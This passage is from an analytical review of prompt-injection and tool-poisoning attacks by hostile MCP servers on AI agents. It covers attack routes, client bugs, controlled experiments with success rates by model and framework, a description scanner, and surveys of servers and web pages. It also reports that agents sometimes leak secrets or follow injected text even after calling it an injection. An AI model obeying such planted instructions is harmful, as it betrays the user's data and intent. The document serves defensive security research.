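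Besides tools, servers can offer resources and prompt templates. Resources are files or other data for the user or the model to read, and a tool result can contain a resource or a link to one. Prompt templates are ready-made messages and workflows for the user to choose from. A hostile template is hard to defend against because the user chose it, so the server's wording appears to be part of the user's request.

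A server can also give the client or the model general hints on how to use the server. An optional extension, Skills over MCP, lets servers supply detailed instructions for an agent's workflows. With features like these, a host has to decide which servers may instruct the model, and about what, because it can't simply treat all text from servers as non-instructions.

Notifications are a smaller risk. A notice that the tool list has changed mainly prompts the client to fetch the new list, which may contain new descriptions. Progress and log messages can contain text, but whether the model reads it depends on the host.

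### When the server asks the questions

Elicitation lets a server ask the user for more information while handling a call. The server can request a form with fields such as a name or a date, or direct the user to a web page. This can make an agent safer. In the release announcement from Model Context Protocol, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase welcomes letting tools confirm with the user before running a query that would delete data.

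Elicitation has stricter client rules than any other route that carries a server's text. Under Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), the client MUST let users review and change their answers before sending a form. For a web page, it MUST NOT fetch the page in advance, and it MUST show the full address, wait for the user's consent and open the page in a way that hides its contents from the model.

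The ban on using forms to ask for passwords, access tokens or payment credentials is weaker, because it binds the server. A hostile server can break it, and the client has no duty to detect that. If the supplier's server sent the bookkeeper a form asking for the bank password, the client could follow every rule and still display the form, along with the server's stated reason for needing the password. The user's main protection is the label showing who is asking.

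Sampling reverses the usual roles even further by letting the server send a prompt to the client. The client's model answers it, and the client returns the answer to the server. This lets a server use a language model without paying for one. The server can propose the system prompt as well as the messages, and according to Model Context Protocol (2025) it can also ask the model to use tools while answering. A hostile server therefore doesn't need to hide its instructions in a description or result, because the protocol lets it submit them openly.

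Safety then depends on the client's review of the request. The same page recommends that users be able to refuse a sampling request, edit its prompt and check the answer before it goes to the server, but requires none of these. Earlier versions also let the server ask the client to include context from every connected server. The maintainers now advise against this option, which would weaken the separation that MCP promises between servers.

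Zhao and colleagues sort these attacks into twelve classes by the part of the hostile server that carries them. *MCP-38* (2026) lists 38 threats to MCP systems more broadly. The two counts can't be compared directly because the boundaries differ. A client's developer can more easily turn Zhao and colleagues' classes into a checklist, because each component of a server corresponds to something the client receives or runs.

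### Ordinary bugs in client software

Some attacks exploit mistakes in the client's code, so the model's judgement hardly matters. The best-known example is CVE-2025-6514, a vulnerability in mcp-remote, a small program that connects hosts designed for local servers to remote ones. When a remote server requires a login, it tells the client which web address to open. According to MCPowered's *MCP security best practices*, versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 of mcp-remote passed this address to the operating system's command line, which could run part of it as a command. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* describes the result as remote code execution on the client's machine.

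This is the same kind of mistake as the older client bugs, and the fix is similar. The Model Context Protocol security guidance now forbids clients from opening addresses through a command line. It also requires them to accept only ordinary web addresses and reject those that contain scripts or point to local files.

A hostile server can also exploit the login process. Before logging in, a client may fetch several addresses that the server supplies, and one of these can point inside the client's private network, which the server couldn't reach itself. If the client runs in a cloud data centre, it might contact the internal service that hands out the machine's access keys, and details could leak back through error messages. The guidance recommends blocking private addresses and checking every redirect. Its only requirement is that clients running on a server consider the risk and apply suitable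 protections.

CVE-2025-54136, which Check Point Research disclosed in August 2025, was a flaw in Cursor that allowed a rug pull on a local server's start-up command. Cursor asked the user to approve each local server listed in a shared project's settings, but it tied the approval to the server's name and didn't check whether the command had changed. Anyone who could edit the project could get a harmless command approved and later replace it with a harmful one, which Cursor would run without asking again. The server didn't have to exist until the harmful command started it. Cursor's developers fixed the flaw by requiring new approval after any change to the settings.

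In April 2026, OX Security argued that local start-up has a design flaw. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) cites the company's estimate that the flaw put up to 200,000 servers at risk. According to MCPowered, products including Letta AI, LangFlow and Windsurf passed unchecked text from a configuration to the command that starts a program.

The maintainers' security guidance doesn't mention OX Security, but it takes a different position, stating that stdio is "not inherently vulnerable". It attributes the danger to products where a separate proxy service can start servers, and where an attacker has already run code in the client.

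A feature for starting local programs has to run commands, so running them is a bug only when a product lets an outsider write the configuration. But if several products make that mistake, a safer default in the shared code would probably prevent more harm than a warning to each developer. The figure of 200,000 is an upper estimate of servers at risk, and it is little help in estimating how many clients a hostile server could attack.

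### What changed in July 2026

The July 2026 revision was mainly meant to make MCP easier to run on ordinary web infrastructure, but it also stops a hostile server from interrupting a user at an arbitrary moment. As Model Context Protocol (2026) put it when announcing the release candidate, "A user is never prompted out of nowhere". Sampling and elicitation must now be part of a request that the client has already made, which gives the client some idea of why the server wants the information.

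The Model Context Protocol requires a server's requests to be associated with a client's request, which closed a route that hardly anybody used. *Require Server requests to be associated with Client requests* reports a GitHub search that found only one project sending unassociated requests, and that project belonged to the proposal's author. A hostile server can also wait for the next tool call and send its request then.

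Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), a server that needs something now returns a list of questions instead of a result. The client collects the answers and resends the original request with them attached. The server may ask again on each attempt until it has what it needs, so a hostile server can try to wear the user down. Model Context Protocol's documentation for its Python development kit explains that the same sampling and elicitation requests still reach the same functions in the client. The client must therefore judge their contents as before.

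A reply can also include a block of data that the client must return unchanged and must not inspect. The security advice for this block covers only malicious clients. Servers MUST treat the returned block as if an attacker controlled it. The lack of a warning about malicious servers probably does little harm, because the block only goes back to the server that wrote it.

Sampling is deprecated, as is roots, a feature that tells servers which folders to work in. Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, gives low use and complexity as the main reasons, but also calls sampling the most security-sensitive of the three features. Removing it would close a route for prompt injection and data theft. Both features still work, though new software shouldn't add them. The Model Context Protocol's register of deprecated features gives 28 July 2027 as the earliest date for a version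 without roots.

Other changes protect the client more directly. A client may log in to many servers through different login services, and a hostile server can try to make it send the attacker a login code from an honest service. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), when a login response names the service that issued it, the client MUST check that name before using the code. Login services are only recommended to include their name, so the client may have no name to check. Clients also MUST NOT reuse credentials from one login service with another.

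The revision also allows more complex parameter definitions, which can refer to definitions stored elsewhere. Clients must not fetch outside references automatically, because a server could then make them contact an address of its choice just by listing a tool. They should also limit how deeply definitions can nest and how long they spend checking them.

The release also includes MCP Apps, an official extension that predates it. The extension lets a server show the user an interactive panel, such as a form or chart, which the host displays in a sandboxed frame. Tools declare these panels in advance so that the host can review them, and any action from a panel goes through the same consent process as a direct tool call. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri warn in *The New MCP Specification* that a compromised panel could still show false prompts and steal whatever data it displays. Their warning concerns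 an attacker who plants a script through an honest server's tool, but a hostile server could write the false prompts into its own panel from the start.

The other risks that Zavodchik and colleagues describe are mostly to servers, such as clients that alter returned data, forge information about themselves, or start resource-intensive tasks and disconnect. They reasonably conclude that the revision shifts security work to developers, but this applies mainly to people who run servers.

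Kale raises a problem that affects clients more. With sessions gone, a server can identify a shopping cart or an open browser window by a handle, a piece of text that the model passes along in later calls. Because the handle is in the conversation, text injected by another server could get the model to reveal it. Kale treats a stolen handle as a valid credential. The Model Context Protocol page on tools advises servers to check on every call that the user is entitled to use the handle. Servers that don't require a login can't check this, so anyone who has the handle has access. The page recommends that these servers make handles hard to guess and short-lived, but that doesn't stop a model from revealing one.

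The revision left the two main injection routes, tool descriptions and tool results, largely unchanged. Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter* still lists work on proving that a server is what it claims to be. In the protocol's list of proposals about tool labels, a proposal to label data by trust and sensitivity was still a draft, and whether to label tool results at all was an open question.

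According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a client built by hand with the new TypeScript development kit keeps using the older protocol, without the improvements, unless the developer switches it over.

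## Controlled experiments with hostile servers

Researchers measure how often models obey hostile servers by setting up such servers, connecting agents to them and counting the attacks that work. The most informative of these experiments is in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026), which varied the model and the software around it separately and recorded what happened after the model asked for a tool.

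### Twelve set-ups and a planted secret

Shaikh and Montaruli, who work at the software company Dynatrace, tested eleven popular frameworks, which are libraries that developers use to build agents and that handle the traffic between the model and its servers. They also tested a twelfth set-up, OpenAI's programming interface with no framework. They ran each set-up with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, a total of 9,720 combinations, from 22 to 24 July 2026.

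In each run, the agent connected to two MCP servers: a legitimate one with tools for handling files and making web requests, and a hostile one that carried the attack, most often in a tool description. Shaikh and Montaruli planted a secret in a folder the agent could read and gave the agent an ordinary request. They also ran a test endpoint, a web address that logged every request it received. The attacks typically tried to make the agent send the secret there.

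An attack counted as successful if the agent read the planted file, called a tool with the test address or the secret among its arguments, or contacted the endpoint. Attacks succeeded in 2,113 (22.9%) of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict. The other 505 combinations ended in errors or had to be skipped. The researchers checked 1,259 transcripts by hand. A second run of the whole experiment gave an overall success rate within 0.1 percentage points of the first.

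### Differences between models

Success rates ranged from 0.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Two other recent Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, stayed below 2%, while the older Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had rates of 12.5% and 14.5%. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 12.4%.

Claude Fable 5's attack success rate of 0.4% excludes runs in which the provider's content filter refused the request before the model produced anything. Shaikh and Montaruli treated these runs as errors. Counting them all as successful attacks would raise the rate to 13.5%, but a blocked request leaks nothing, so 0.4% is the fairer figure.

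A low rate doesn't always mean that a model recognised the attack. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description, so it clearly recognised the attack in many runs. The rates for DeepSeek-R1 (3.6%) and Google's Gemma 3 27B (4.1%) are harder to interpret, because Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how well each model did its ordinary task without an attack. A model that handles tools badly would also rarely leak a secret.

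Recognising an attack didn't always stop a model from complying either. Claude Sonnet 5 complied only ten times, but in four of those cases it described the text as a prompt injection before making the harmful call. Kawada and Kellis found a similar gap between judgement and action in logic problems.

All 45 scenarios also build on published techniques, and every model faced the same set. Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that some models may have met similar attacks in training, so this exposure could explain part of the gap between models. The rates don't measure how a model would fare against an attacker who adapts to it, which developers test separately.

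Every run had a single user request, so the experiment did not test servers that behave well at first and turn hostile later in a long conversation. It also measured mainly leaks, so it would have missed the false data that worked so well in the tests by Rostamzadeh and colleagues.

The results by type of attack are less solid than the results by model. The attacks that the study groups as tool poisoning covered 26 of the 45 scenarios and succeeded in 27.2% of runs. But ten of the fourteen categories had only about 200 runs each, equivalent to one scenario run across all models and frameworks. The highest success rate, 51.9% for an attack through a tool's parameters, may therefore reflect the wording of one scenario as much as the method of attack. Four scenarios described a mechanism, such as a notification from the server, without using it. The 10% success rate for "notification injection"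 therefore comes from claims about notifications, not from attacks carried by real ones.

### What the frameworks added

Nine of the twelve set-ups had average success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. One of them was OpenAI's interface without a framework, at 25.3%, so the eight frameworks in this group made almost no difference on average. But Llama 4 Maverick's rate differed by 36.5 percentage points between the best and worst of the nine set-ups, and the median model's by 10.2.

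The other three frameworks differed for reasons unrelated to spotting attacks. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, because its code rarely completed the outgoing call specified in an attack. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating AG2 as safer, since the model still generated the harmful call. They also have no figures on whether legitimate calls fail in the same way.

Pydantic AI had an attack success rate of only 16.6% because it refuses to register two tools with the same name. In 14 scenarios the hostile server copied the name of an honest tool, so 250 runs ended before the model read anything. Attacks succeeded in 123 of the remaining 492 runs, or 25%, which is close to the rate for the other frameworks. smolagents had the highest rate, 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as Python code, and Shaikh and Montaruli suspect that this sidesteps training based on the usual tool format.

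The name collisions also complicate the comparison. In five frameworks, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, the researchers' own test code merged the two servers' tool lists and kept the hostile tool when two tools had the same name. Without that step, the framework would have failed or dropped one of the tools. Some of those failures might have protected a user by accident, as Pydantic AI's rule did.

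Shaikh and Montaruli also read the frameworks' code and found no deliberate defence against tool poisoning. None of the frameworks checks descriptions for instructions, limits their length or compares a new description with the previous one, so a rug pull would go undetected. Agno can ask the user to confirm a call, but Shaikh and Montaruli don't count this as a defence because it leaves the description unchecked. This standard is strict, since letting the user refuse a call is one of the protections that MCP recommends. These automated runs had no user to refuse calls.

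### Why few successes were verified leaks

In 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks (12.1%), the secret reached the test endpoint. In another 487, the agent contacted the endpoint without sending the secret, and in the remaining 1,371 it never contacted the endpoint. The share of secrets received is low mainly because of how the researchers built the test, so it doesn't show that most attacks failed at the last step.

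In 1,067 of those 1,371 runs, the agent put the test address into a call to one of the hostile server's own tools. These tools recorded the call and returned a placeholder without making a web request, so nothing could reach the endpoint. In 290 runs the agent read the planted file, which doesn't involve the network, and in 14 it used a tool the scenario had forbidden.

A real attacker wouldn't need a separate address, because a hostile server receives whatever the agent puts into a call to its tools. Shaikh and Montaruli don't report how many of the 1,067 calls contained the secret, so the true number of leaks is at least 255 and could be much higher. Of all 9,215 runs, 2.8% ended in a verified leak and 8.1% in some contact with the endpoint.

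The 290 file reads are the weakest evidence. There were no comparison runs without poisoned tools, so some agents might have opened the file anyway while looking around the folder. Not counting these runs as successes would lower the overall success rate from 22.9% to 19.8%.

Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, discovered a more serious grading error in their own MCP experiment. Their grading program used the label that marked a run's tools as poisoned when it decided whether an attack had succeeded. If B is the record of what the agent did, a sound grader f should satisfy

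f(B, clean) = f(B, poisoned),

because changing the label doesn't change the agent's behaviour. Theirs failed this test. An agent that used two tools exactly as the user had authorised got a benign grade with clean tools and an "attack success" with poisoned ones. When Ahmed and Abbas graded the runs again without the label, 58 supposed attacks turned out to be ordinary authorised work. Three transfers of protected data and one case of unauthorised forwarding remained. Their 10,200 recorded runs also shrank to 180 distinct requests, since they had set the models to give the same output every time.

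Shaikh and Montaruli base their grading on the agent's actions, which makes this error less likely. A call that contains the test address probably resulted from the attack, because the agent would have had little other reason to use that address.

### A scanner for tool descriptions

Since no framework checks descriptions, Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that does. It flags descriptions that contain encoded text or patterns typical of instructions, or that exceed 500 characters. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios. It also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%) from ten public MCP servers, so a user with 50 tools could expect three or four false alarms.

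The other two checks caught nothing that the search for instruction patterns had missed. Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that recommended another tool on the same server. Such recommendations are useful to a model but hard to tell apart from attempts to steer it.

Some of the 25 scenarios that passed the scanner put the attack outside the description, while others phrased it as a company policy or wrote it in another language. Attacks that combined a foreign language with a claim about compliance succeeded 66% of the time, so the scanner missed some of the most effective ones. It also missed text hidden in invisible characters, but those attacks never worked on any model.

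Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that a scanner is only a partial control. They recommend combining it with a check for changed descriptions and with validation of tool results. The 20 rejections may overstate how well the scanner works, because an attacker who knew its patterns could avoid them.

### Five rejected reports

Shaikh and Montaruli reported five problems to four organisations, which rejected all five reports. The developers of MCP's software development kit rejected a report about rug pulls, answering that the protection is "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". In response to another report, LangChain's developers said that their library should pass on a server's information exactly as it arrives and is the wrong place to validate it. A second report to LangChain concerned a function that silently skipped the check of a tool's inputs, and the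 developers said it was working as intended.

Microsoft rejected a report about AutoGen, another agent framework, because the attacker would already have to control the MCP server and AutoGen's documentation tells developers that such servers are trusted. The company deepset gave a similar reason for its framework, Haystack. It expects users to vet outside servers as they would any other outside service, but it agreed to make this clearer in its documentation.

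Shaikh and Montaruli call the result an accountability vacuum. Some of the replies are reasonable. A library, for instance, can't know which instructions its user would welcome. But together the replies leave most of the work to whoever runs the agent, who has to vet each server in advance and then review the calls. A rug pull or an unclear approval dialog can defeat those checks.

The five reports are a small sample and concern different flaws. Only the one to deepset was about tool poisoning itself. The experiment didn't include AutoGen, though it did include AG2, a separate project that grew out of AutoGen.

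### Why other experiments report higher rates

Earlier experiments with poisoned tools found higher success rates. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used 1,348 test cases built around tools from 45 real MCP servers. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve kinds of attack, including some in tool results. *When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran 32 cases through one application, the coding assistant Cline.

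| Study | What it varied | What counted as success | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and Montaruli | 12 set-ups, 18 models, 45 scenarios | A telltale tool call, a read of the planted file or contact with the test endpoint | 22.9% on average |
| Wang, Gao and colleagues | 20 model settings, 1,348 cases | The model requests a harmful call to an honest server's tool | 36.5% on average |
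| Zhang and colleagues | 10 models, 12 kinds of attack | The attacker's goal shows in the agent's workspace, for example as altered data | 40.35% on average |
| Liu and colleagues | 8 models, 32 cases | A harmful side effect in a sandbox, such as a new file | 72.3% to 99.7%, depending on the model |

These rates can't be ranked because the same behaviour can count as a success in one study and a failure in another. In MCPTox, an attack fails if the agent calls the poisoned tool itself, on the grounds that this isn't stealthy. Shaikh and Montaruli count calls to the hostile server's tools as successes, and such calls make up about half of their total. MCPTox also stops once the model has written its request for a tool, so it can't show whether the call would have run.

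The averages also depend on the mix of attacks. Zhang and colleagues weight all twelve kinds equally, although a single model can respond to them very differently. GPT-5 complied 98.75% of the time when a tool requested a parameter it didn't need, but only 0.33% of the time when a tool result was written to look like a message from the user. Their example of an unneeded parameter is the name of the language model, which is fairly harmless to reveal. The agent also had no legitimate tool to use instead in those tests, so refusing the parameter could mean abandoning the task.

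Two of the studies tested Claude Sonnet 4. Attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time in Liu and colleagues' tests and 52.5% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Counting only the attacks that Zhang and colleagues placed in tool descriptions, the rate was still only 66.9%. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the attacks, the tools and the software around the model.

Attack success rates are hard to compare outside MCP too. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on success rates that measure different things. Their paper is mostly about jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) cites evidence that the rate also changes with the number of attempts an attacker gets, the model's settings and the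 wording of the prompt.

Comparisons within one study are safer, but they only weakly support the conclusion that more capable models are more vulnerable. All three earlier studies suggest this, on the grounds that such models follow instructions better. It holds to some extent for weaker models. Liu and colleagues saw Qwen3 32B escape some attacks because it couldn't carry out the steps. But in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 had a lower rate (37.2%) than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini (58.6%).

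In Shaikh and Montaruli's results, the newest Claude models were far more resistant than earlier ones, while Mistral Large 3 did worse than its predecessor. A model needs some ability to carry out an attack, but beyond that, its developer's refusal training seems to matter more. They attribute the differences mainly to such training. They also repeat the warning that better instruction-following may make models more susceptible, but their own figures for Claude give it little support.

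Liu and colleagues also compared two ways of delivering the attack. Poisoned descriptions succeeded 82.8% of the time on newly added tools and 95.2% of the time on existing tools that the attacker had altered. The researchers suggest that agents examine familiar tools less closely. If so, rug pulls and compromised servers would be more dangerous than newly added tools. However, the two sets of cases also used differently worded attacks, which may explain some of the difference.

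AgentDojo, an earlier benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024, gave agents multi-step tasks in a simulated environment and placed attacks in tool results. Wang, Gao and colleagues moved attack text from benchmarks of this kind into tool descriptions, where it almost never worked. The text contained a command but no reason to carry it out during an unrelated task. AgentDojo's original results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are old and the results don't carry over to poisoned descriptions.

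### Finished applications

A finished application adds settings, warnings and approval dialogs to its framework. Researchers at the New York Institute of Technology examined these in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*. In November 2025 they tried four attacks on each of seven applications: reading private files, logging the user's activity, creating a misleading link and running a script from the internet. They graded the outcomes as safe, partial or unsafe.

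Of the 28 combinations of application and attack, 16 were safe, 7 partial and 5 unsafe. Cursor was unsafe against all four attacks. Cline was safe against three but ran the remote script. Claude Desktop had three safe results and one partial, although the study's conclusion reports an attack success rate of 0%. Five of the seven applications didn't check tool descriptions, in line with what Shaikh and Montaruli found in the frameworks.

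The researchers conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model, the opposite of Shaikh and Montaruli's result. The evidence for this conclusion is thin. Most applications ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Gemini CLI used a Google model, Langflow an older Claude, and Cursor its default mix of models. The researchers also attribute several of the safe results to the model refusing. Cursor's poor results could therefore come from the application, the models or both.

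Still, the application made some difference. With both programs running Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack on private files failed in Claude Desktop but partly succeeded in Claude Code. The two terminal programs avoided the misleading link because they couldn't display clickable links.

The grades are based on observation, not on a success rate over repeated attempts, and some are debatable. For example, Cursor and Cline ran the remote script when explicitly told to, which doesn't necessarily mean they were tricked.

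### Tools that a web page offers

WebMCP is a proposed way for websites to offer tools directly to an agent in the user's browser. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens if a script on such a page is hostile. The site itself can be honest, because sites often load scripts from other companies, for example to show advertisements. Lee and colleagues gave three models four tasks, from searching articles to updating a graphics driver. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the hostile tool and data from the task reached the attacker.

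The most effective attacks gave the model no sign that anything was wrong. When the script registered its own tool under a legitimate tool's name before the legitimate tool was registered, every attack succeeded. When it removed the legitimate tool and took over its name, 94% of attacks succeeded. An agent that chooses the right tool name will still call the script's tool, and newer models did hardly any better than older ones. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026), an analysis of the proposed standard, traces the weakness to a tool list that doesn't record where each tool came from.

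These takeovers were easy to notice afterwards, because the agents completed their original task in fewer than a fifth of runs. Attacks through a misleading description succeeded less often, in 59% of runs, but the agents still finished the task in 81% of runs, so a user who checked only the result would probably have missed these attacks.

Small changes to a tool's definition had large and inconsistent effects. When a read-only label was the only encouragement to call a tool, agents called it in 87% of runs in one test and 6% in another. The tests used different tool names, and Lee and colleagues found that an official-sounding name could raise the success rate even when the description contained no instructions.

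Lee and colleagues also tried two simple defences. One tied each tool name to the origin that first registered it, and the other restricted what data a tool from another company could receive. These defences didn't make the models any harder to fool, and the agents still called the hostile tool in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker. The experiment used a stand-in for WebMCP, and the researchers enforced both rules in their own test client, so a real browser may behave differently.

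### An agent that should expect an attack

Most agents have no particular reason to suspect a tool, but a penetration-testing agent, which looks for security holes in systems with their owners' permission, should be more careful. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026), a survey of such agents, treats the system under test as an untrusted source of information.

In *Cybersecurity AI: Hacking the AI Hackers via Prompt Injection*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) had a cybersecurity agent examine a hostile web server. The server's pages contained text designed to make the agent run commands on its own computer. They tried 14 versions of this attack ten times each, and 128 of the 140 attempts (91.4%) succeeded. The paper also gives a figure of 100%, which means that each of the 14 versions worked at least once.

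The agent's job seems to have made it more vulnerable. The hostile page presented a harmful command as evidence of a security hole, and the agent had instructions to investigate and exploit such holes. In one example, the agent's software had marked the page as data, but the model still followed the text on it. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think the marking may have made the page look more trustworthy, but they didn't test this.

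They then added several layers of protection, including filters for suspicious text and commands, and none of 140 further attempts succeeded. But they wrote some of those filters to match the techniques in their own attacks, and Mayoral-Vilches leads the development of the agent they were protecting. Other researchers have since built *ATOBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares how penetration-testing agents behave when a target's evidence is honest and when it is deceptive.

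## Surveys of deployed servers and server directories

The experiments above start with an agent that has already connected to a hostile server. In surveys, researchers have tested whether directories would list a malicious server, probed deployed servers for weaknesses, and searched web pages for instructions aimed at models. The surveys published so far don't count the hostile servers and the agents that call them, so they can't show how often agents connect to hostile servers in ordinary use.

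### Getting a malicious server listed

Many users find MCP servers through online directories. In *Beyond the Protocol*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) submitted a test server to Smithery, MCP.so and Glama, which at the time listed more than 7,000, 13,000 and 5,000 servers respectively. The test server offered a weather tool whose code called a disguised second function. An attacker could have put any code in that function, but Song and colleagues included nothing harmful and stated in the project's documentation that the server simulated an attack.

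All three directories listed the server without a warning, and Glama labelled it "safe to use". The directories link to a server's GitHub page instead of storing its code, so an author can change the code after the listing appears.

The result suggests that nobody at the directories read the documentation or nobody acted on it. It is weaker evidence about their code scanning, because the code did nothing harmful and Glama's label was technically correct. One harmless server also can't show how many malicious servers the directories contain.

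Song and colleagues then asked 20 people to choose servers for a travel-planning agent from an imitation directory. Four of its 13 servers were malicious (the paper's introduction gives a total of 12). Participants chose 3.15 servers on average, and 15 of the 20 (75%) chose at least one malicious server. This is close to the 71% expected if each person had picked three of the 13 at random.

Next, the researchers told participants that four of the servers were malicious and asked them to identify which. One person found all four and eight found none. The average was 1.15, slightly below the 1.23 expected from naming four servers at random, although some people may have named fewer than four. The six participants who worked in security found 2.2 on average, and the others 0.7.

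The sample was small and came from university mailing lists, research institutes and personal recommendations. Eighteen participants already knew something about MCP, so ordinary users might do worse. But participants also knew that the directory was a simulation, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files.

In interviews, nine participants said they stopped reading warnings and permission requests closely after the first few uses. One of them, the person who had found all four malicious servers, checked at first and then decided to "just approve everything by default". At least 14 said that star ratings, verified icons and a platform's assurances made them more trusting. A label like Glama's could therefore make users less careful with a server that nobody has properly checked.

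### Abandoned addresses and home computers

*Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article in The Hacker News by the head of OX Security's research team, describes a larger survey of directories. The company, which sells security products, collected 15,465 listings from five directories and reduced them to 5,095 distinct hostnames, the names clients use to find servers on the internet.

OX concludes that the directories have no review at all. In 2025, however, Song and colleagues saw that Smithery marked some servers as scanned by automated tools, though no check kept their test server out. OX also points out that a remote server can run different code from the code in its public repository, which a reviewer can't detect from the repository alone.

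The most relevant finding for clients is that some listed servers had been abandoned. About 2.3% of the hostnames no longer led anywhere, and six belonged to expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The new owner would receive requests from every agent still set up to call the old server and could send back any reply. A user who had approved an honest server would then be connected to a stranger's, without any break-in. Six domains are few, and the danger depends on how many agents still call them, which a survey of listings can't measure.

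OX's other figures are less relevant to hostile servers. About 23 of the hostnames (0.45%) used consumer tunnelling services, which give a program on a personal computer a public address. Such a computer may lack the protection of a professionally run server, but its owner is probably a hobbyist rather than an attacker. Another 15.6% of hostnames led to machines outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia. A server's location is not evidence of an attack, though it matters to a company with rules about where its data may go.

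### Weakly protected servers

Most large surveys of running servers look for poor security, such as a missing login or a bug that lets a stranger run commands. These weaknesses endanger a server's clients only if an attacker takes over the server or plants text in it.

Suppose the supplier's invoice server requires no login. If strangers can only read the invoices, the supplier and its customers lose privacy, but the bookkeeper's agent still receives unaltered replies. If strangers can also edit the remarks field, they can put text into the agent's context. If they can run commands on the server's computer, they can replace the bank account number on every invoice.

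For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, to find 28,715 candidate servers. They sent each an MCP greeting, and 7,973 replied as live MCP servers. A random check of 100 of these found one error. Of the live servers, 40.55% let clients use their tools without authentication, 29% required a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth, a standard way for users to grant a program access to their accounts.

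A missing login is not always a mistake, since a server that only searches public documentation may not need one. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers, and most appeared to be tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One was a company's internal customer database, which let anyone look up more than 5,000 records. This leak was serious, but the victims were the company and its customers, not the agents that used the server.

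The survey counted each combination of network address and port as a separate server, so some servers were counted more than once. When the researchers examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers, they set aside 387 as duplicates. Duplicates could make the 40.55% share without authentication too high or too low, depending on whether they were more or less common among open servers than among the rest. The survey also leaves out servers on users' own computers and inside company networks.

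Zhou and colleagues could fully test the login process of only 119 servers, and all of them had at least one flaw. Some flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account, which could also endanger the user's agent if the attacker changed something in the account that the agent later read. However, Zhou and colleagues assumed that the servers themselves were honest and uncompromised, so their results don't show how many are hostile.

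*Exposed by Design*, published in August 2026, goes further by testing how servers behave. Nicolás Padilla, an independent researcher, gathered candidates from eleven sources, including directories, code repositories and internet scans. Four rounds of checks in July 2026 confirmed 640 live servers, about 3% of the 21,000 that one scanning company had estimated in May. Padilla ran a full set of automated tests on 414 of them, checked the most convincing results by hand, and reported 68 vulnerabilities.

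The study's most prominent figure is that 91.8% of the 414 servers lacked OAuth. Some of these servers used fixed tokens or keys, so they weren't all open to everyone, although the paper's discussion calls them "unauthenticated". In the one round that counted servers whose tools needed no credentials at all, there were 106 among 464, or 23%. Padilla's full tests also excluded servers that answered the first contact with an authentication error, which left fewer well-protected servers in the sample and raised the 91.8%. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, 69.55% of servers lacked OAuth.

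Padilla's software also reported "tool poisoning" on 47 of the 414 servers. This category combines two different problems, so the figure is not a count of hostile servers. One test checked whether an outsider could add a false tool to a server's list, which would make the server the target of an attack. Other tests looked for suspicious instructions in the server's own descriptions, or for tools that changed without notice, which could mean that the server was attacking its clients. *Exposed by Design* gives only the combined figure, and Padilla hasn't yet measured how often each test raises a false alarm. The study also states that attacks on clients are outside its scope.

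Its results show how an attacker might use an honest server to attack its clients. Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that appeared to let a caller run commands without credentials. Anyone who could run commands on a server's computer might be able to change the server's replies. Padilla identified these tools mainly from their names, descriptions and parameters and sent only harmless test commands, so attackers may be able to use fewer of them.

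Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) no longer responded as MCP servers three days later. Padilla attributes most of the losses to temporary deployments and to developers' computers going offline. Of the 41 servers with the most severe problems, only 9 (22%) stopped responding, so an attacker would usually have had more than three days to exploit them.

### Instructions on web pages

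An agent that opens a web page is a client of the website's server, whether or not it uses MCP. Researchers have counted text on web pages that is hostile, or at least looks hostile. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They reviewed all the matches, some of them in groups, and rejected more than half, including tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

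This figure is a minimum, because the search covered only known phrases and would miss many attacks that are disguised or written in other languages. A hostile site can also show its injection only to AI agents and send the archive's crawler an ordinary page. The archive leaves out most pages behind a login, including much of social media. Agents also don't visit pages at random, and attackers will try to put text where agents are likely to read it.

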